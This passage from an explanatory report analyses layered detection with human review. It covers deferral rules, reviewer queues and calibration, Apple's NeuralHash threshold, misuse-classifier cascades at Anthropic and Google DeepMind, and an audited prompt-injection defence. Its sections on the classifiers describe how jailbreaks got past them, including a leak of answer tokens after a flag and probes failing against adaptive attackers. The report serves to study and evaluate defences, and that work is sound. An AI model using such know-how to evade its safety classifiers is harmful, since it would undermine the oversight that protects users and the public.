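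*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) avoids the training by using conformal prediction, which produces a set of possible answers that includes the right one at a chosen rate. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) identifies a limit on any system that picks either the machine's answer or the expert's. In its example, the machine and the expert each have a different piece of information about each case, and neither piece is enough to determine the answer. Even a perfect rule for choosing between them fails when both are wrong. A system that combined the two pieces could get some of those cases right.

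Reviewers' accuracy also varies during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. If the example reviewer's rate fell by the same 11 points, from 80% to 69%, the referral band would narrow to between about 1.1% and 22%.

Mou and colleagues built a system that uses the expert's recent record to decide which cases to defer. It outperformed ordinary learning to defer in tests on everyday images, chest X-rays and hate speech, though the experts in those tests were simulated. A real system would have this record only if somebody verified the expert's decisions soon afterwards, which is another cost. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) instead treats accuracy as a function of how much work the reviewer has already done, and sets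 upper and lower limits on the reviewer's share of the cases.

### When there are more cases than reviewers can read

At three minutes each, the 10,940 flags in the running example take 547 hours to read. If the million cases arrive over a month, three or four people can read the flags. If the cases arrive in a day, it takes 68 people working eight hours without a break. On the largest platforms, reviewers can read only a tiny fraction of what users post. Facebook had 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in the spring of 2023, according to company figures cited in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024), or four million posts a month for each reviewer.

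If reviewers can't read the whole band, they should start with the cases where review has the largest expected saving. For the example's reviewer, the saving is the cost of the cheaper automatic option minus 15 + 90*p*. It peaks at 31.6 units for a case at 2.4%, and falls to 21 units at 10% and 7 units at 20%. Within most of this band, lower scores should therefore come before higher ones, though many people would start with the highest. If some cases take longer than others, reviewers should rank them by saving divided by reading time.

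Lykouris and Weng give another reason not to rank by average score alone. Some kinds of post are all mildly objectionable, while others range from harmless to very harmful. A program that can't tell the posts in the second group apart will make more serious mistakes on them, so human review may be more useful there even if the group's average is further from the borderline.

Even a small shortage of reviewers produces a growing queue. Suppose 10,940 flags arrive each day and the reviewers have time for 10,000. After 30 days, about 28,000 flags are waiting, and a new one waits nearly three days for a decision. During that time, a harmful post may stay online or an innocent user may stay locked out. The organisation could tell its reviewers to hurry, which would probably make them less accurate, or it could let 940 flags a day stand without review. Each review in the example saves about 23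 units on average, so skipping 940 at random would lose about 21,500 units a day, and skipping the least valuable reviews would lose less.

The band should therefore depend on the length of the queue. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) derive a rule for when a language model should pass a doubtful question to human experts. Passing one on uses the experts' time and delays every question behind it, so the best policy does so only when the expected harm from a wrong answer outweighs both combined. The total delay grows quickly as the queue lengthens. In the simplest version of their model, where experts finish at most one question per time step, clearing a queue of 20 involves almost four times as much total delay as clearing a queue of ten.

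In the running example, if each review caused 20 units of delay to other cases, the band would shrink to between about 1.8% and 10.7%. If it caused more than 31.6 units, no case would be worth reviewing.

Saketos and colleagues tested their method on medical questions. Taking the queue into account made no difference when the experts finished each question before the next arrived, but it was essential for keeping costs down when they were slower. For moderation, Lykouris and Weng propose a similar rule that estimates the cost of delay from the number of similar posts already waiting. They prove that relying only on the AI, or sending everything to people, causes a loss that grows at least in proportion to how long posts remain in view. With their rule, the loss grows only with the square root of that time. Both models assume human reviewers are always right, so they leave out errors caused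 by fatigue or hurry.

### When the scores are wrong

A referral band is useful only if the detector is *calibrated*, meaning that its scores match how often cases are real. For example, 10% of the cases with a score of 0.1 should be real. Calibration can fail badly when the base rate changes.

Suppose developers train a detector on a set in which half the cases are real, and its scores are calibrated for that set. A score of 0.90 then means the odds that a case is real are nine to one. When only one case in 1,000 is real, the same score means odds of about nine to 999, or a probability of 0.9%. The reviewer in the example should therefore see cases with raw scores between about 0.89 and 0.997, which correspond to probabilities of 0.008 to 0.25. If the organisation instead applied the 0.008 to 0.25 band to the raw scores, its reviewers would see only cases with less than one chance in 2,900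 of being real. The system would also act automatically on every case with a raw score above 0.25, and nearly all of those people would be innocent.

This is a realistic danger, since real cases were common in the test sets that Abbasi and colleagues audited. An organisation that knows its base rate can correct for this with the same arithmetic, but it can find other calibration errors only by checking scores against labelled cases. Muric and Minton recommend this check before choosing thresholds, though they expect their general results to hold if the errors are mild.

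The cases reviewers label in their normal work are not enough for this, because they all come from inside the band. Saketos and colleagues describe how the problem can perpetuate itself. If a system overestimates its accuracy at some confidence level, it stops sending those answers to the experts, and no evidence arrives to correct the estimate. To prevent this, their algorithm uses the lowest accuracy consistent with the evidence, so it keeps deferring to the experts until it has enough labels. Lykouris and Weng reserve one place in the review queue for a post that is useful mainly for its label.

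Another option is to review a random sample from outside the band, but the sample has to be very large when the cases are rare. In the running example, a sample of 1,000 unflagged cases would probably contain none of the 50 misses.

### Waiting for several flags

One flag is often weak evidence, but several on the same person can be much stronger. In 2021 Apple announced a design based on this idea for finding known images of child sexual abuse among photos people uploaded to iCloud. It used a *perceptual hash* called NeuralHash, a short code that is meant to stay the same when somebody resizes or crops a picture. The phone would compare each photo's code with the codes of known abuse images.

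Apple (2021) expected to set the initial threshold at 30 matching images per account. Below the threshold, encryption would prevent the company from seeing or counting the matches. Above it, a second, independent hash would check the matching images, and then human reviewers would look at small versions of them. Apple would disable the account and report it only after the reviewers confirmed the finding.

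Apple compared 100 million ordinary photos with the database of abuse images and found three false matches. It then assumed a false-match rate of one in a million and chose a threshold intended to keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion. The assumed rate is about 33 times the measured one, though Apple described this safety margin as two orders of magnitude.

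Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* explains that the threshold follows from the assumed error rate, the target and the size of the photo library. Apple assumed that every library was larger than the largest real one. Working backwards from a threshold of 30 gives a library of about six million photos. For a library of 100,000 photos, an error rate of one in a million gives roughly a 10% chance of at least one false match, but the chance of 30 false matches is many orders of magnitude below one in a trillion.

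A calculation of this kind has to assume that false matches occur independently of each other, although Apple does not state this assumption. Suppose somebody takes photos in bursts of 30 almost identical shots, and a false match on one shot means a false match on all of them. A library of 100,000 photos then contains about 3,300 bursts. With the error rate per photo still at one in a million, the chance that at least one burst produces 30 false matches is about one in 300. This is an extreme case, but a perceptual hash is supposed to treat near-copies alike, so some clustering seems likely.

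False matches may also depend on what people photograph. Sarah Jamie Lewis, in *Revisiting First Impressions*, pointed out that nobody outside Apple knew what its 100 million test photos showed, and that the hash might not work equally well on all kinds of image. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, later found evidence of such a difference. Among 202,599 photos of celebrities' faces, 24 shared a code with a visibly different photo. An equally large set of photos without people contained no such matches. They compared photos within each set, not with the abuse database, so the result does not give an error rate for Apple's system. But it suggests that false matches could accumulate in the accounts of people who photograph faces more than other things.

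The one-in-a-trillion figure also excludes deliberate attacks. Educated Guesswork notes that somebody could create innocent-looking images with the same codes as abuse images, and that the second hash would protect against this only if it stayed secret. The human reviewers could still have seen that the images were innocent.

Waiting for 30 matches also misses some real cases. A reviewer would never see the case of someone with 29 known abuse images, however well the hash worked. In *Apple's CSAM detection technology*, an assessment that Apple published, Forsyth (2021) called the system's miss rate for individual images "moderate" but expected it to catch nearly anyone who stored many of them. Apple withdrew the system after criticism over privacy and security, so there is no operating record to compare with these predictions.

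An AI company could count flags per account in a similar way and send an account to a reviewer after, say, five flags. At the running example's false-positive rate of 1%, if flags were independent, an innocent user who sends 100 requests would have a 63% chance of at least one flag but only a 0.3% chance of five or more. However, a nurse who asks about drug overdoses every day might set off the same false alarm each time and soon reach five. The rule would also miss somebody who sent a single dangerous request.

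## Tests of automated second-stage checks on AI systems

An AI company has to check every exchange, meaning a user's request and the model's answer, for misuse before it can count how often any user has been flagged. The most accurate classifiers are language models, and running one on every exchange adds noticeably to the cost of the service.

A cascade reduces that cost. A first stage that uses little compute checks all traffic and escalates suspicious exchanges to a second stage, which is more accurate but uses more compute, and which determines whether to block them. Developers can set the first stage's threshold low because it escalates exchanges instead of refusing them. When it flags an innocent exchange, the second stage runs once and the user usually notices nothing. The threshold also has to be low, because the second stage never checks an attack that the first stage misses.

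The saving is easy to estimate. Let *c* be the cost of the first stage as a share of the cost of the second, and *e* the share of traffic that it escalates. Compared with running the second stage on everything, the cascade costs

c + e

If the first stage costs a third as much as the second and escalates 10% of traffic, the two stages together cost about 43% as much as running the second stage on all traffic. If the first stage is almost free and escalates 5.5%, the total is about 5.5%.

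### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Both of those examples come from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described the company's first system in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote a "constitution" listing permitted and forbidden kinds of content, used a language model to generate examples of each, and trained classifiers on the examples. One classifier checked the request and another checked the answer as the model produced it, and either could stop the exchange.

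Letting either check block an exchange reduces misses but adds false positives. About 14% of a sample of attack prompts from a bug-bounty programme succeeded against the model's own safety training. Adding the request classifier lowered this to 2%, and adding the answer classifier lowered it to 0.5%. However, the prototype that the bounty hunters attacked refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

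In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues introduced the successor system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They first replaced the pair of classifiers with one that reads the request and the answer together, because some harmful answers look harmless without the request. They then put a smaller classifier in front of it, and later replaced that smaller classifier with a *probe*, which calculates a score from numbers the guarded model already produces internally while it writes. A probe therefore adds very little computation. In one example in the paper, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of one), compared with about 8 billion for a small separate language model.

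| System | Cost of checking (first row = 100) | Serious breaches per million attack attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

An attack counts as a serious breach here if it gets answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

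The last row describes the version intended for production. Anthropic ran it for a month in shadow deployment, in which a system scores live traffic without acting on it. Out of every million exchanges, the probe escalated about 55,000. The second stage combined the probe's score with a separate classifier's, in nearly equal parts, and flagged about 500, clearing 99% of the escalated exchanges. If the probe had made the decision alone, it would have refused about one in 18 of all exchanges.

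### How much of the gain came from layering

The final system uses about 43 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but layering produced only part of that reduction. Retraining the large classifier from a newer model, with a more efficient pipeline, cut compute by a factor of three. Adding the small first stage brought the total reduction to a factor of 5.4, so the first stage contributed a factor of about 1.8, compared with 2.3 from the formula above.

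The small classifier read all the traffic at a third of the price and accounted for about 77% of the remaining cost. Escalating fewer exchanges would have saved little, so the developers needed a cheaper first stage. Switching to the probe reduced the cost another eightfold, almost exactly as the formula predicts (0.43 ÷ 0.055). The two layering steps together cut the cost by a factor of about 14, and the newer model and pipeline cut it by a factor of about three.

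Layering did much less for false positives. The systems in the first two rows of the table, which had no first stage, refused only 0.073% and 0.038% of traffic. Adding the small first stage left the rate almost unchanged at 0.036%, and switching to the probe raised it to 0.050%. Cunningham and colleagues compare this final rate with the 2025 system's 0.38%, but the rate was already well below 0.38% before they added a first stage. The 0.38% is also a rough figure, based on about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and the 2025 system covered a narrower subject.

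The cascade helped mainly by making it practical for Anthropic to use a good classifier on all its traffic. Accuracy improved mostly from reading requests and answers together and from better training.

### Whether the two stages make the same mistakes

A second stage adds little if it repeats the first one's errors, so Cunningham and colleagues also compared how their classifiers' scores ranked about 7,000 exchanges from attackers whose material was not used in training. The rankings from the probe and an external classifier differed more than those from two external classifiers. Combining the probe with the external classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two external ones, and used less compute.

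All three were trained on the same kind of examples. The most likely reason for the difference is that the probe uses the guarded model's internal states, while the external classifiers use the text. This supports the advice to choose a second check that uses different evidence from the first.

The researchers chose the weights for each combination using the same exchanges on which they compared the combinations. This makes the results look somewhat better than they should, though equal weights did nearly as well. More importantly, every exchange in the comparison was an attempt to get harmful information, so the lower correlation concerns only misses. A second stage can clear more false positives when the two stages wrongly flag different harmless requests, and a low correlation on attacks does not show that they do. The probe on its own flagged more harmless scientific requests than the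 external classifiers did.

### Google DeepMind's cascade for Gemini

Google DeepMind tested a similar combination on requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) gave their probe two thresholds. The system passes prompts that score below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the upper one. A general language model with written instructions decides on prompts that score in between. This is a referral band with a language model in place of the human reviewer. In Anthropic's system, by contrast, the probe cannot flag an exchange without the second stage.

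To set the thresholds, they used a weighted average of error rates in which the false-positive rate on ordinary prompts counts ten times as much as the miss rate. A single missed attack still counts for more than a single false positive, because there are far more ordinary prompts than attacks. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, one miss would count as much as about 100 false positives.

By this measure the probe had an error of 2.64%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's cheaper general models, had 2.04% at more than 10,000 times the cost. The two had different weaknesses:

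| Test set | Error | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts | Wrongly flagged | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions | Wrongly flagged | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Plain requests for attacks | Missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Published jailbreaks | Missed | 8.7% | 2.4% |
| Attacks from automated red-teaming | Missed | 20.7% | 42.5% |

A cascade that sent 8% of prompts to Flash had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost. These figures probably describe different settings, because running Flash on 8% of prompts of typical length would cost about a twelfth as much as running it on all of them. Sending more prompts to Flash than in the best setting made the results worse. Human reviewers also make results worse when they take cases outside the range where they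 help.

The ranking of the settings is uncertain because most of their error bars overlap and the researchers traced the curve of costs and errors on the test data. They argue that this does no harm when only one parameter varies, but the best point on such a curve still tends to look slightly better than it is.

The first stage also limits how well the cascade can do. One older type of probe missed 99% of the attacks in a test set unlike its training data. If such attacks scored below the lower threshold, the language model would never receive them. The newer probes did far better on that set, and Google has used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini. But Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

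### A language model in front of the human queue

A language model can also work between a detector and its human reviewers. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited such a system, which they had built. It screens text for prompt injection, the planting of instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The Model Context Protocol is a standard way to connect such agents to tools.

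The system applies fixed rules to each text and compares it with known examples, then allows it, denies it or refers it to a person. An optional language model examines some of the referrals. The developers ran 5,000 texts through the system with and without this model and checked every decision.

| | Without the language model | With the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | 1,525 | 1,525 |
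| Referred to a person | 3,424 (68.5%) | 1,932 (38.6%) |
| Denied | 51 | 1,543 |
| Innocent texts denied | 23 | 72 |
| Precision of denials | 54.9% | 95.3% |

If referrals count as flags, the system flagged 178 innocent texts (11.7%) and missed 182 attacks, both with and without the language model. If only denials count, it flagged 1.5% of innocent texts without the model and 4.7% with it. A published false-positive rate for a system with three outcomes therefore means little unless its developers say how they counted referrals.

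The model shortened the human queue by moving 1,492 texts from referral to denial in about 68 minutes of computing time. At three minutes each, people would have needed about 75 hours to read them. But the system also denied 49 more innocent texts without human review. The model gave inconsistent verdicts within 23 of the 360 sets of identical texts it checked.

The rise in precision from 54.9% to 95.3% overstates the model's contribution because the starting figure was artificially low. Without the model, all 23 denials of innocent texts came from a component designed to inspect the output of tools. The software ran it on the incoming text, where words such as "password" triggered it. Of the model's own denials, 96.7% were correct, which is a fairer measure of its contribution.

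That figure depends on a collection in which 70% of the texts were attacks. With the same error rates and one attack per 1,000 texts, fewer than 1% of the system's denials would be correct.

The base rate also affects whether one of the system's design choices is a good one. The model judged 90 of the referred texts harmless, but another rule in the software prevented it from clearing them. Of these, 57 were harmless and 33 were attacks. In this collection, letting the model clear them would have reduced the total cost of errors only if a miss cost less than 1.7 times as much as a false positive. In a million texts with one attack per 1,000, letting the model clear such texts at the same error rates would remove about 37,400 harmless texts from the human queue and add nine or ten misses. At the running example's costs, that would be well worth doing.

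The earlier layers had a larger effect on accuracy than the language model. The system's fixed rules flagged 52.7% of innocent texts and 83.5% of attacks. The later stages lowered the rate for innocent texts to 11.7% and raised the rate for attacks to 94.8%. They improved both rates because they could add flags as well as remove them.

Those results probably overstate the system's accuracy. About two thirds of the texts consisted of another text inside one of five standard frames, and the frame alone revealed whether the text was an attack. On distinct texts without frames, the system found 85.8% of attacks and flagged 21.1% of innocent texts. The developers had also tuned the system on the same collection.

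### A language model behind a security scanner

The language model in the audited system could deny a text but not clear one. Sun and colleagues gave their model the opposite task of dismissing false findings from a website security scanner.

The scanner found 70 of 87 real security holes and raised 21 false alarms. On their own, the six language models in the study found 95% to 100% of the holes but also flagged 50% to 85% of the harmless cases. When a model instead checked the scanner's findings, it dismissed ten of the 21 false alarms but also 16 of the 70 real holes, even with the best prompt and a separate verdict for each finding.

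In the running example, a check with these rates would save 238,000 units by clearing about 4,760 false positives, but lose 434,000 units by also clearing about 217 hits. The net loss would be about 196,000 units, before counting the cost of running the check.

This is because the model's verdicts depended more on the type of hole than on whether the hole existed. All ten false alarms it removed concerned SQL injection, a flaw that lets outsiders run commands on a website's database. For this type, the model dismissed 83% of the false findings but also 72% of the real ones, so it could barely tell them apart. For two other types, it kept all 36 real findings and all five false ones. Sun and colleagues attribute the trouble with SQL injection to the websites' responses, which look much the same whether the hole is real or not.

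In the main test, the software sent each suspicious request to the website again and gave the model the new response. The model removed ten false alarms this way, compared with seven when it received the scanner's stored responses. Because the test included only 21 false alarms, this difference is weak evidence that new responses help. The 95% interval for the share removed runs from 19% to 76%.

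The bundling problem also appeared when Sun and colleagues repeated the test with another scanner, which groups its findings differently. Of its 27 false alarms, 26 were in groups that each contained between four and 19 real holes, so a single verdict per group could not have removed any of them without also dismissing real holes. Separate verdicts removed eight of the 27 false alarms and kept 48 of the 55 real findings. This was better than the result with the first scanner, but it would still lose money at the running example's prices.

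### Misses that nobody counts

Developers tested all four of these AI safeguards and scanner cascades themselves. They know their systems well, and Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş used that knowledge to correct errors in their own earlier reports. But developers also choose the test cases, the thresholds and the definition of success, and they have an interest in good results.

Outside testers can find failures that a company's own programme does not. No participant in Anthropic's bounty programme found an attack on the two-classifier cascade that drew detailed answers to all the target questions. Experts outside the programme did find one, using automated tools and considerable effort.

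Counts of successful attacks are also too small to rank the systems reliably. Anthropic's final version had one serious breach in about 198,000 attempts. At the earlier cascade's rate, that many attempts would have produced 1.7 breaches on average, so the apparent improvement could easily be luck. The model being guarded also changed between the two tests.

Live traffic provides a much larger sample, but without labels showing which exchanges were real attempts at misuse. In Anthropic's shadow deployment, the system flagged about 500 exchanges per million. If one exchange in 10,000 were a real attempt, at most 100 of those 500 flags could be correct. If one in 100,000 were, at most ten could be. Few users will notice a flag rate of 0.05%, but most of those flagged may still be innocent.

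Misses are even harder to count. Suppose a system misses one real attempt in every million exchanges. A company would have to read about three million randomly chosen exchanges to have a 95% chance of finding at least one miss. At three minutes each, that would take 150,000 hours. Companies therefore estimate misses by staging attacks themselves or recruiting people to do so.

Attackers in these tests may behave differently from real ones. Sharma and colleagues note that participants in their programme earned a reward once an answer reached half the detail of an unguarded model's, so they had little reason to look for stronger attacks. But they also received feedback on which attempts had worked, which a real attacker without expertise would lack.

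Deliberate attacks can also reveal faults outside the classifiers. In the same programme, Anthropic found that one reported attack had appeared completely successful because the surrounding software continued to send up to 128 tokens of an answer after the classifier had flagged it.

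## Experiments on how well people catch a detector's mistakes

The reviewer in the running example clears 80% of the false positives and wrongly clears 5% of the real cases. Both figures are invented, but the argument for human review depends heavily on them. Researchers can measure these rates for real people by giving them cases with known answers, including some that a detector got wrong.

### Checking face matches

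Face recognition software gives each pair of photos a similarity score and reports a match if the score passes a threshold. A match between photos of different people is a false positive. Staff often check the software's matches without any training, on the assumption that everyone knows how to compare faces.

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested 801 untrained volunteers on the errors of four commercial algorithms with similar accuracy. For each algorithm, they found the thresholds at which it would match one in 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 pairs of strangers. They then took the three highest-scoring pairs of strangers from each of the three score ranges between these thresholds. Each volunteer judged the nine false matches from one algorithm, mixed with three true matches.

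The volunteers accepted 8.5% of the false matches from the lowest range and 21% of those from the highest. The figure for the middle range was about 10%, judging by the published sensitivity scores.

A stricter threshold removes the easy errors first, so the ones that remain are harder for a reviewer to catch. Two strangers who share a face shape and little else get a modest score. Strangers who pass a threshold of one in 100,000 usually look alike to people as well as to the software. A reviewer is therefore more likely to make the same errors as the algorithm on high-scoring pairs.

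A strict threshold can still be the better choice. Suppose the police compare one photo with a million others, none of which shows the right person. If reviewers accept false matches at the measured rates, and pairs above the highest range fool them 21% of the time as well, the search ends like this:

| Strangers matched by the algorithm | False matches in the search | Left after review | Share removed by review |
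|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pair in 1,000 | 1,000 | 88 | 91% |
| 1 pair in 10,000 | 100 | 11.5 | 89% |
| 1 pair in 100,000 | 10 | 2.1 | 79% |

With strict settings, a search ends with about two wrong identifications instead of 88. Edakoth and colleagues warn that these settings increase the risk in law enforcement, which is true of each false match that reaches a reviewer but not of the search as a whole. At the strictest setting, the reviewers' detection rate fell from about 91% to 79%, and the share of errors they accepted more than doubled. The paper's discussion incorrectly says that the detection rate itself fell by more than half.

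The volunteers did worse on true matches, accepting only 67%. If the reviewer in the running example wrongly cleared a third of the 950 hits, the extra misses would cost about 627,000 units. Clearing 91.5% of the false positives would save only 457,000, so the review would lose money even without counting the reviewer's pay. The costs are different in a police investigation. A false match there can lead to a wrongful arrest, so losing some true matches may be acceptable.

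The study is less conclusive than the number of volunteers suggests, because they judged only 39 different pairs of faces between them, and the 67% comes from six of those pairs. The researchers had chosen the true matches with the lowest scores above the strictest threshold, so these were probably harder than most. The volunteers also saw three pairs of strangers for every true match, which may have encouraged them to answer "different".

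The small number of pairs matters even more for the comparison between algorithms. In the highest range, reviewers accepted about 17% of the false matches from two of the algorithms, 24% from another and 29% from the last. Each percentage is based on three pairs of faces, and another three might have produced a different ranking. It is still sensible for buyers to consider how well people can check an algorithm's errors, as Edakoth and colleagues suggest.

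The volunteers never saw the algorithm's output, so the results show how well people judge the photos on their own. Staff in real systems often know that the software has declared a match. The photos were also of passport quality, and those used in practice are usually worse. However, trained examiners would probably do better than these volunteers.

### Missing what is rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with a simulated baggage search. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

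Many laboratories have since replicated the result. A meta-analysis by Horowitz confirmed the effect, and a newer one by Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, collected 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Experiments with radiologists and airport screeners show that the effect also occurs in professionals.

One leading explanation is that when targets are rare, people give up the search sooner and need more evidence before they call something a target. In Horowitz's analysis, the second change accounts for most of the effect. It raises misses and usually lowers false alarms, just as a stricter threshold on a detector does. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, emphasise attention instead, based on an experiment with 60 people.

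If misses and false alarms were equally harmful, requiring more evidence for rare targets would minimize the total harm from errors. In screening, this habit is harmful because a miss is much worse than a false alarm, and people seem to adjust more to how often targets appear than to how harmful a miss is. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that higher rewards for some targets helped people find rare ones, but that prevalence had a stronger influence than reward.

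The effect also depends on whether people are told the right answers. Caruso and colleagues describe a face-matching experiment by Papesh and others in which it appeared only with this feedback. People learn from the feedback that nearly every case is negative, so they expect the next one to be negative too. Without feedback, people who sort items into categories sometimes do the opposite and widen a category as its members become rare. By analogy, a moderator who sees fewer threats over time might start to count rude jokes as threats.

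This makes it hard to predict how reviewers of AI misuse flags would behave. Unlike participants in the feedback condition of these experiments, they seldom find out whether a decision was right. Other experiments without feedback, on road hazards and diseased blood cells, found neither a clear rise in misses nor a reliable widening of the category.

A first-stage detector raises the prevalence of targets among the items a reviewer sees, to 8.7% in the running example. That should help, but 8.7% still counts as low prevalence in this research. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when prevalence is 10% or below.

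A filter that removes only the most obviously negative cases helps much less. Wolfe pointed out in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that if about 0.4% of women in a screening programme have cancer, letting AI dismiss half of the mammograms raises the rate among the rest only to 0.8%. He suggested testing whether radiologists would behave as if the rate had risen much further.

### Following a machine that is wrong

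*Automation bias* is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues demonstrated it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), a well-known study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave them reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

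| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Every reading in the experiment came with a suggestion, so the table doesn't show how the radiologists would have done alone. Part of the gap comes from right suggestions helping them and part from wrong ones misleading them. Wrong suggestions were also unusually common, at 30%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, praises the design but cautions against applying the experiment's percentages to hospitals, because the AI was simulated.

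*Automation bias in action*, a newer British study by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, tested ten readers from the national breast-screening programme with a median of 14 years' experience. They judged a set of mammograms unaided, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (July 2026) reports that, for the 14 cancers the tool missed, median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool, or from ten cancers to between five and six.

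Eye-tracking showed that the readers looked slightly less at these cancers when they had the tool. They fixed their gaze on them 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47, and for 0.54 seconds at a time instead of 0.56. These changes seem too small to explain why they missed almost half the cancers they had found without it. The readers may have seen many of the tumours but judged them harmless because the tool hadn't marked them.

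Wrong flags had the opposite effect to wrong clearances. Readers correctly cleared 21% of the 14 healthy mammograms that the tool flagged when working alone, and 39% when using the tool. The tool shows a score with each flag, and a low score may have reassured them. On one healthy mammogram with scores of 10% to 35%, six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when working alone, but only two did with the tool. Practice may also have helped, since the unaided round always came first.

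Experience appears to protect readers from wrong flags in particular. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine radiologists to examine 20 brain scans for aneurysms (weak, bulging arteries). Ten scans included at least one false flag from a commercial AI product. Inexperienced readers were certain that nothing was wrong at the flagged spots in 19 of 30 readings without the product but in only seven with it, and the number of follow-up MRI scans they recommended rose from nine to 21. The very experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the product.

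With only three readers at each level, this experiment is weak evidence about experience on its own, but it fits the other two. Dratsch and colleagues found that inexperienced readers were the most likely to follow suggestions that were too alarming, and the British readers, who resisted wrong flags, were mostly experienced. Resisting wrong flags is the most important skill for a reviewer who sees only flagged cases, because that reviewer never sees the cases the detector missed.

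Two of the radiologists in Kim's study also said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it. More experience wouldn't solve that problem, because the reader already correctly doubts the finding but fears the legal consequences of dismissing it.

In other recent experiments, wrong advice also changed decisions, though less than in Dratsch's study. In a Milan study reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, radiologists followed deliberately wrong recommendations about a third of the time. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes trainee radiologists who saw wrong estimates of cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases they had classified correctly, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to fit the estimate. An organisation that checks only whether its reviewers label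 cases correctly would miss these errors.

Readers can still do better with AI than without it. In Kim's study, overall sensitivity rose from 88% to 97% with the product, and specificity stayed at 79%. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* also reports that AI support made radiologists more accurate. The net effect depends on how often the AI is wrong. If it misses 10% of cancers and lowers readers' sensitivity on those by 32 percentage points, as in the British experiment, overall sensitivity falls by 3.2 points. To offset that, the AI would have to raise sensitivity on the other 90% of cancers by about 3.6 points.

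A language model used in place of a human reviewer can have the same problem. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim about an earlier screening could change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge could inspect the evidence. Telling the judge to ignore earlier results is at best a partial solution, because suppressing their influence also removed helpful corrections.

### When people and AI do worse together

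A reviewer can accept too many of a model's wrong answers and still reject too many of its right ones. Suppose an AI model answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and a reviewer who can't tell which answers are wrong follows it 85% of the time. When the model is wrong, the reviewer is also wrong 85% of the time, which looks like too much trust. But across all the questions, the reviewer is right only 78% of the time, and would have been right 90% of the time by always following the model.

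Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked for this kind of loss in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The losses were in tasks that required a decision. People working with AI did significantly better on tasks that involved creating something, such as text.

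The most useful finding for layered checking is that combining people with the AI beat either alone when people were the more accurate of the two, but adding a person made the result worse when the AI was more accurate. This supports giving reviewers only the cases on which they are better than the detector. The studies in the analysis appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, so many tested models much weaker than today's. As models improve, adding a person will worsen the results on more decisions, unless the person has information that the model lacks.

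### Recognising text written by AI

Some people are much better than others at detecting AI-written text. An early study, *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark et al., 2021), found that untrained readers did no better than chance at telling text by the language model GPT-3 from human writing. Brief training raised accuracy to at most about 55%.

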